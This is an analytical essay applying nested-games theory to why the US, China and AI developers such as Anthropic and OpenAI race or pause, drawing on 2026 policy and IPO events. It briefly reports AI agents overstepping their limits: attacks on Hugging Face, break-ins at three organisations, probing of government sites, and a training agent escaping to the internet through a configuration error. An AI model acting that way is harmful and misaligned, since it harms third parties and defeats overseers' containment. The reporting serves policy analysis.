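Political donations give politicians a better reason to race than votes do. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Donald Trump's inauguration fund raised a record $239 million, including $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched the political fund Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million. It supports candidates who back the industry and opposes policies that it thinks would help China lead in AI. Because the public seldom votes on AI, a politician who supports racing can gain a lot from donors focused on the issue while losing few votes.

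The security bureaucracy has a stake too, like the defence planners Oye described. In 2021 a government commission chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt called for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from about $800 million that year to $1.8 billion in 2024. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the idea of an arms race with China as an asset for American companies because it wins them government patronage.

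That money doesn't show that the companies' arguments are insincere, or that it is why officials accept them. Transformer traces the Biden administration's controls on chip exports to a small group of officials and researchers who feared that AGI was close and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. Some of them had worked on catastrophic risks for years. Their beliefs explain the policy even if they gained nothing domestically from it.

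A leader may also hold a sincere belief that someone else's interests put there. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. If that has happened, the lobbyist is playing a nested game, but the president who believes him is not. She would go on racing if the donations stopped, and would stop if better intelligence showed her that China wasn't racing. (Transformer and Rendall and colleagues are not independent here. Both rely on work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, with whom the Transformer article's author is writing a paper on the subject.)

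The change of president in 2025 is a rough natural experiment, because China and the technology changed little during the handover. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day in office and later loosened the chip controls. His senior advisers on AI came from investment firms and technology companies, while Biden's came largely from think tanks and universities. Policy changed with the domestic arena, as a nested-games explanation predicts. But Trump's advisers also held different beliefs from Biden's, which could explain the change too. Transformer reports that one of them, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as a harmful distraction that events had disproved.

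### What do China's leaders gain?

A nested-games explanation of a race assumes that states are racing, and it is unclear whether China is. The AI+ Initiative, the country's main plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. According to Transformer, its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will explore ways of developing general AI. The government also hasn't made a concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would need.

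On the other side, Roussel and colleagues quote critics of a ban who point to Alibaba. Its chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment, shortly after the Future of Life Institute called for a ban. But American companies are spending hundreds of billions on data centres, and one company's plan is weak evidence about the Chinese state.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. If so, the Party's domestic arena rewards spreading AI through factories and hospitals more than being first to superintelligence. This may reflect a real difference in aims, or China may be holding back because it has fewer advanced chips, in which case its restraint could end once it gets more.

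If China is holding back for now, American racing is harder to explain. A state whose rival pauses should pause too once *C* is above 1.59, since the threshold of 8.86 applies only when the rival races. American politics may also end China's restraint. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of Trump's AI Action Plan, which says the United States is in a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. In the earlier example, where only state A had a domestic gain, state B raced because of A's voters. Here A's rhetoric would also change the politics inside B.

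### Trump's refusal to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Trump rejected the idea. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote, and he said the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. Later that month he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

Electoral incentives don't explain Trump's position well, because most voters in the polls want restraint and he cannot run for president again. Industry influence explains it better, but if Trump simply wanted to please AI companies, he could easily have agreed in September with Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had just endorsed Amodei's call, at least in part. He may have been listening to other companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued in August for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow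 geopolitical rivals". Executives may also ask for a slowdown in public and something else in private, in which case only a record of their private requests would settle whether industry influence explains his position.

Sincere belief fits what Trump said, but leaders say such things for many reasons, and it fits less well with his claim to be ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race so that it could spend part of its lead on safety. The model partly supports this. A state whose lead gives it an 88% chance of winning would match a rival's pause, however large or small the harm from a catastrophe, because racing adds little to its chances. A government that followed Aschenbrenner's plan would by now be spending heavily on safety, or offering to pause if China did. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has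 shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend, and the administration's cuts to the federal workforce in early 2025 targeted probationary staff, who included most of the government's AI specialists.

That lack of concern is what we would expect if Trump misjudges the risk. If he thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, he doesn't need a gain at home or a plan for using a lead in order to race. On this explanation, he should also become more cautious as the evidence of danger grows, whoever is donating. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July was such evidence, and the voluntary accord he signed in September was a very small step toward caution.

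Trump's response to a federal law on AI will help show whether he is racing for votes or because he believes in the race. If he has been racing for votes, he has reason to move towards the majority in the polls before the next presidential election, to help his party. If he believes in the race, he would veto a law that slowed AI development, even if his own party's candidates urged him to sign it.

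### Selling chips to a rival

But the US government has also repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips, and it now lets Nvidia ship its H200, a powerful AI chip, to China under certain conditions. A state that believed it was in a race for global dominance would be unlikely to sell its rival such chips. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the United States hasn't consistently been racing.

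Suppose two states are racing and chip exports cut the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 73%. In the model, with a winner's advantage of 1, the sale lowers the leader's expected payoff by about 0.13 of the value of a safe win. By the switching condition, the sale makes sense only if the weighted gain at home exceeds this loss. If the leader thinks the winner's advantage is only 0.3, the loss falls to 0.04, and a much smaller favour to Nvidia is enough to justify the sale.

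Some companies clearly gain at home. Nvidia called the export controls "misguided", and a trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed tightening them. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and were looking for markets abroad. Anthropic wanted the controls kept tight. The government sided with the companies that wanted to sell abroad, and sided with them again when they opposed safety rules. A wish to please one part of the industry explains both policies, but a belief that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate explains only the resistance to safety rules.

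A different belief also explains both. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". On this view, it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own, so the sale helps the United States win the race. *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026), an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, likewise describes the conditions on H200 sales as American leverage over Chinese industry. Phenomenal World gives this view some support, arguing that the controls spurred Chinese innovation at least as much as they contained it.

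Sacks had invested in technology companies, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, so his belief and his interests favored the same policy. A case where they conflicted would be more informative. If it became clear that China's own chipmakers were growing just as fast despite the H200 sales, someone who accepted Sacks's argument should want to stop the sales, because they would give up a lead without slowing those chipmakers, while someone who valued Nvidia's support would continue them and look for another argument.

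Misjudged risk is the weakest explanation here. A leader who underestimates the danger of superintelligence has more reason to race for it, but no more reason to help a rival do so. If he doubts that superintelligence is coming at all, as Krishnan doubts that AGI is near, he sees little advantage in winning and little to lose by selling to the rival. But he should then also see little to lose by pausing, so it is odd that he resists a pause so strongly. The two policies fit together more easily if he thinks of AI as an ordinary industry in which America should sell as much as it can, which is what its exporters would like him to believe.

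It is also possible that no single person weighed the two policies against each other. One group of officials may have resisted safety rules while another handled exports, each for its own reasons. Searching for the payoffs of "the United States" would then fail just as it did for the company whose three executives voted in a cycle.

### Agreeing to talk

In spring 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Around the same time, according to Transformer, the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. In September they agreed to a dialogue and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

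Talks barely set back a racing state in the principal arena, so even a small gain at home is enough to justify them. A president can show worried voters that he is doing something while development goes on at full speed. But a leader who sincerely believed in the race would also have agreed to talk, because he would want a way to stop an accident from turning into a war. So would a leader who had just raised his estimate of the risk, because he would want to find out what the other side knew.

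States would find it harder to agree to inspections just for show. Katzke and Futerman describe what other scholars call the transparency-security tradeoff, which they think has caused many arms control treaties to fail. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own state in a war. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on superintelligence could avoid this problem because building it would need enormous data centres that satellites can spot, and states could keep these separate from their military computers.

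If they are right, the United States could offer to have its largest data centres inspected in return for the same access in China, with a modest loss of security. The political damage at home would be greater, because the companies that own the data centres would have to let Chinese inspectors in. A president who feared a Chinese superintelligence more than anything would still have good reason to make the offer, because it would make one less likely. If he refused because the companies objected, and records of his talks with them showed this, that would be better evidence for the nested-games explanation than any of the decisions of 2025 and 2026.

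## Do linked arenas explain why AI developers race?

AI developers have investors, customers and employees, much as a president has voters and donors. Their leaders also talk about catastrophe more freely than presidents do. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In October 2026, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Within a month it had raised over $100 billion. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu comments that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety".

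Companies list everything that might go wrong in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list is weak evidence of what its writers fear. Still, Anthropic's list was unusually long. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that it ran to 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX, which sold shares in June. Amodei also gave his own estimate outside any legal filing. Why does someone who believes this keep building?

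### How much is one developer's pause worth?

A developer may race even if it thinks the danger is large, because pausing removes only the part of the danger that it adds. Suppose a developer puts the harm from an AI catastrophe at 1,000, on the same scale as everything else it cares about, so that each percentage point of probability is worth 10. If it pauses for a year while its rivals carry on, the probability falls by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth 2. But it loses 5, because some investors hold back their money and some researchers leave for companies that are still building, so it races. If all the leading developers paused together, the probability would fall by 3 points, which is worth 30, and the developer would join in even if it still lost 5.

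This is a nested game in Tsebelis's sense. If only the danger counted, the developer would be 2 better off pausing than racing. It races because pausing would lose it 5 with its investors and staff, which satisfies the switching condition.

The result depends on how much the developer minds the harm. With the other numbers unchanged, pausing alone is better than racing only if the developer values the harm at more than 2,500, but a joint pause is better above about 167. Between those values, a developer deciding alone will race, but it will sincerely offer to stop if the others do.

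A joint pause might not last, though. A developer that breaks away saves the 5 that pausing costs it and adds some of the danger back. If it adds more than half a percentage point, it loses more than it saves, so the pause holds without enforcement, as in an assurance game. If it adds less, it breaks away, and the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. (If the only developer still building would also win everyone else's customers, the temptation is greater.)

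A developer might also race because it thinks it is more careful than its rivals. Suppose it believes the probability of catastrophe would *rise* by 0.1 points if it left the field to them. Pausing alone would then lower its payoff by 1 even if pausing had no other disadvantage, so it would race. We can explain that choice without an outside arena. The table labels this explanation "presence" and the earlier one "pressure". It also includes a developer that gives little weight to harm to the public.

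| Explanation | Value of pausing alone | Pauses alone at a cost of 5? | Pauses alone at a cost of 1? | Joins a joint pause at a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Presence | −1 | No | No | Yes |
| Little weight on public harm (100 instead of 1,000) | 0.2 | No | No | No |

If he means it, an offer like Amodei's to slow down if others do is therefore evidence against indifference. It doesn't show whether pressure or presence explains the racing, because both kinds of developer would make the offer and would behave differently only once they could pause without losing much.

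### What investors can do

Investors are the obvious source of pressure. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft registration for a share sale, four days after saying it had raised $65 billion privately. In the public sale, which closed on 20 November, Anthropic reported selling 956 million new shares at $83 each, and its bankers then bought 147 million more. It also planned to sell about $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The public sale and the planned private sale total nearly $118 billion before fees.

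Those investors were paying for growth. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic's estimated value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, after its quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without such constraints.

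But the new shareholders can't order the company to speed up. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticizes the fact that they will have no voice in how the founders run it. The law also gives Anthropic's directors some protection. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis says that Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than its directors had been told it was worth, and that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form meant to let directors weigh the public good in such cases. Its founders therefore can't say that the law forces them to race for profit.

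Shareholders would find it just as hard to enforce restraint. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the company's board. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), outside investors can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. In the blog essay *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

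Shareholders can sell their shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that Amodei has a 1.3% stake, worth nearly $20 billion at the sale price. A 10% fall in the shares would cost him about $2 billion on paper. The founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, so only about $400 million of that loss would come from what he will keep, but the full loss would matter to him if he cares about what the donations could achieve. The share price also matters to employees who own shares, and to the company if it needs to raise money again.

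It doesn't seem to need to soon, since Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in hand before the sale. But Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes whatever happens to its business. Like the revenue in Zuber's oil example, the payment doesn't affect the comparison, so the commitments are not in themselves a reason to race. They become one if a pause makes it more likely that the company can't pay. The commitments equal about five years' revenue at October's annual rate of $81 billion. A company in that position can afford a short pause much more easily than a long one.

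### What customers would do

Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, and that none of the big American developers has led the market for long. This suggests that customers would soon leave a developer that stopped releasing models. Anthropic would not necessarily lose 80% of its sales after six months without a release, though, since many customers switch to the newest Claude model simply because it is available and would keep using the old one unless a rival's was better.

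Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gives a rough idea of what happens when rivals pull ahead. Mowshowitz attributes much of the company's slower growth to a period when its models compared poorly with others, though he also mentions a claim that sales are seasonal. Revenue was still 47% higher than in the second quarter, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), but an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million, partly because of heavier spending on computing power.

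Sharma suggests that a board should ask its finance chief what a 90-day delay would cost before it approves a launch. An outsider can roughly estimate this for Anthropic, whose annual rate of revenue rose by $10 billion in October. If a delay stopped growth of that size for 90 days, the company would lose just under $4 billion of revenue over the period, or about 3% of the cash Mowshowitz counted. The bigger loss would come afterwards, because sales would be running $30 billion a year lower than without the delay, and some customers who had signed with a rival might not come back.

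A finance chief would probably think the company could afford a three-month pause but be alarmed by a year-long one. This fits the pressure explanation for refusing a long pause, but a shortage of money is a poor explanation for refusing a short one.

### What staff and governments would do

If a developer pauses, researchers who want to work on the most advanced models could leave for a company that is still building them. Anthropic lists the loss of key staff among its risks. But racing has also driven employees away. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not on a safe path, and their company became OpenAI's closest rival.

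If the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter about competitive pressure, are typical, a joint pause would do little or no harm to a developer's relations with its staff and might improve morale. The letter is weaker evidence of how the signers would react if their own employer stopped alone. They may also be unlike their colleagues, since employees content with the pace have no reason to sign.

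Governments buy AI and can punish the companies that make it. In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in court, winning most of its case in August and losing before a divided appeals panel in September.

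Nothing comparable seems to have happened to a developer that paused. When OpenAI decided in August to delay GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, it told the White House, and a White House official confirmed this without criticism in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Pausing also gives a developer some protection against the government. Anthropic told investors that an accident at any leading developer could lead to sweeping regulation of the whole industry. A developer therefore has a selfish reason to want its rivals to be careful, and to support rules that make them so.

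### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. In February 2026 it removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic said the world could become less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without them.

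That is the presence explanation almost word for word. But if it is sincere, it is odd that Anthropic made the promise at all. One possible reason is that the company later changed its mind about its rivals. Another is that the promise was easy to make while it was unlikely to restrict the company.

Suppose the promise brings in 1 point of goodwill from staff and the public, whether or not the company ever has to keep it. Keeping it means pausing alone, which in the pressure example gains 2 and loses 5, for a net loss of 3. If the chance of having to pause is *p*, the promise is worth 1 − 3*p*, so it is worth making when *p* is below one-third and worth dropping when *p* is above that. The company's payoffs stay the same throughout, and only *p* changes. A developer that believed in the value of its own presence would lose 6 by pausing alone, so for it the promise would be worth making only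 when *p* is below one-sixth.

So the removal shows that Anthropic expected to be worse off if it paused alone, but not in what way. In the same month, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon have its way on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and lost federal business. A company that would give up any principle to please outsiders would have given in, so it is harder to believe that outside pressure alone explains the policy change. However, those issues differ from the danger of losing control of AI, and federal business may have been a small part of Anthropic's sales.

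The revised policy may eventually produce better evidence. According to Sharma, Amodei and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, but the board and the trust must both explicitly approve going ahead if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risks anyway. A dated record of that approval, with the reasons, would show whether the directors discussed the danger from rivals or the next quarter's finances.

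### OpenAI's first pause and the release of Astra

The other decisions in the table came within about two months of one another.

| Decision in 2026 | New evidence of danger | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|
| August: OpenAI reveals a two-week pause in training | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Astra might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks | The attack was public |
| August: Anthropic reveals a pause in higher-risk training | Its models had broken into three organisations | It was preparing to sell shares |
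| Early September: OpenAI releases Astra to selected users | None that argued for a release, but new safeguards were in place | The release was already some weeks late |
| 20 September: OpenAI pauses training again | An agent in training had reached the internet | Few outsiders knew of the escape |
| Late September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did badly in internal safety tests | Amodei had called for the industry to slow down |

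OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's first pause to the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might reach "Critical", the top level on its scale of hacking ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as wanting "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model would act as its makers intended. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, when it judged that its new security requirements had been met.

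The pressure explanation, that a developer loses too much by pausing alone, can still account for OpenAI's two-week pause. OpenAI was repairing a fault in its own systems, not trying to reduce the danger from the whole race, and a company can remove nearly all the danger from its own fault by itself. Suppose the fault carries a 10% chance of another attack like July's, which would cost the company 40 in lawsuits and lost customers. Repairing it is then worth 4. If a year's pause costs 5, a two-week pause costs about 0.2, so even a company that cared nothing for the public would stop and fix the fault.

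A developer's short pause after its own accident is therefore weak evidence about why it races the rest of the time. It does show that a developer can sometimes pause despite competition.

OpenAI then released Astra, which it had rated Critical. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had been "delayed a certain number of weeks" because everything stopped after the attack and the company then spent extra time on safety. OpenAI first gave access to a small group that included the US government and companies in its cybersecurity programme, and planned to widen access as it learned how they used the model.

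OpenAI's staged release was a third option besides racing and restraint, though an analysis that allows only those two moves would have to count it as racing. Suppose a full release earns 5 from customers and adds danger that the developer counts as a loss of 4, while a limited release earns 3 and adds danger counted as a loss of 1. The limited release is then worth 2, the full release 1, and no release 0. If these were OpenAI's payoffs, it would have released the model because of the customer arena and done so slowly because of the danger.

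### OpenAI's second pause

In the August case, the attack showed OpenAI that its containment was weak, and it also alarmed customers, officials and the press. Because the evidence of danger and the outside arenas changed together, we can't tell from the timing which made the company stop.

OpenAI's pause in September comes closer to separating them. An agent the company was training exploited a configuration error, got onto the internet and reached another company's chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) dates this to 20 September. *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* (Asianet Newsable) reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause began on the day of the escape. OpenAI told the public some days later, so customers and regulators can't have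 been reacting to the escape when the pause began. This favours the danger as the cause.

OpenAI may still have acted with their future reaction in mind. It expected to disclose the escape, and saying it had stopped at once would look much better than admitting it had carried on. The Associated Press also linked the pause to a series of incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. If that is right, the government's likely anger was one reason for the pause.

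The way the pause ended also points to danger as the reason for it. OpenAI set teams of its own agents to break out of its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access. The company patched the faults and now trains its most capable models without internet access, a lasting restriction that a company interested only in headlines would have had less reason to adopt. By then it had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

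The pressure explanation would gain support if OpenAI had cut the pause short when a rival launched something better. To check this, an outsider would need to know when OpenAI's engineers finished the repairs and when its managers wanted to restart. Internal records of those two dates would be better evidence than any of the company's public statements.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it holds models back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards" and that its new requirements slow its releases.

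Holding the model back may have been only a small sacrifice. A new model brings in customers, and outsiders couldn't have known about the test results. But businesses pay for AI agents that do what they are told, so an agent that exceeds its authority is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. The developer may have been protecting the public, its sales or both.

A better test would be a model that customers would love but that frightened its makers. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, makes a similar point about Anthropic in Ortutay's article, saying the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly". None of the decisions of 2026 clearly meets that description.

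### Anthropic's pauses and its share sale

Anthropic also had accidents. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). On 31 August it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its higher-risk training for several weeks.

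It did this while preparing the biggest share sale in history. If investors reward only speed, a company should be least willing to pause in the months before it asks them for money. But an accident just before the sale could have ruined the sale, so investors may have made a pause more attractive. Pressure from investors could therefore explain either pausing or continuing.

OpenAI's chief executive called a share sale in 2026 "ill-advised", and the company put off its own until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak. The other developer was about to sell shares, yet both paused for a few weeks in the same summer, after similar accidents. This suggests that the accidents mattered more than the date of the share sale, but a comparison of only two companies, each watching the other, can't show much more than that.

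The completed sale should be more revealing, because it reduced the funding risk of pausing. Suppose that 4 of the 5 lost by pausing in the example came from the risk of losing funding and 1 from the risk of losing staff. If nearly $118 billion of new money cuts the funding part to 0.5, the total falls to 1.5, less than the 2 that pausing alone is worth. A developer under pressure should now be willing to pause alone, while one that believes its own presence in the race is valuable should still be unwilling.

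Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next model became public about ten days after the sale closed. This fits the pressure explanation, since the company slowed down once it had the money. Three facts weaken this evidence. Anthropic already had $131 billion in hand, so funding may not have been holding it back before. The Democrats had won Congress a few weeks earlier, and a company asking for a law to slow everyone down has reason to slow down first. And Amodei had been warning since September that AI was speeding up its own development, so the company may have been responding to greater danger rather than to a change in another arena.

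Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down further only if the whole industry does. If he is right, six weeks may be about as long as it will slow down alone. He also notes that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A company with that plan can accept a short delay to its next model, but hardly a pause that stops it from using its models to build better ones.

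### Where beliefs come from

Even if the presence explanation is right, outside arenas may determine who holds the belief. Someone who thinks the world would be safer without another AI developer is unlikely to found one, and investors are unlikely to fund a founder who says so. The people who end up in charge will therefore tend to believe sincerely that their company does good by existing. They would keep racing even if they stopped caring about money, as the presence explanation predicts, although money helped put them in charge.

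Players in simulations race even though they have no real shareholders and can't lose real staff. In role-playing sessions that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, people acting as technology companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. They usually cooperated only when a government made them, and deception was common even then. So the contest itself, or people's ideas of how technology companies behave, may be enough to produce racing, and investors and customers may only speed it up.

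A government or foundation could test this by offering to cover the wages, computing bills and lost sales of a developer that stopped training for six months while its rivals carried on. If the developer had been racing to avoid those losses, it should accept a generous enough offer. If it refused, and said that the world needed it at the frontier, we would at least know that its investors' money was not keeping it there.
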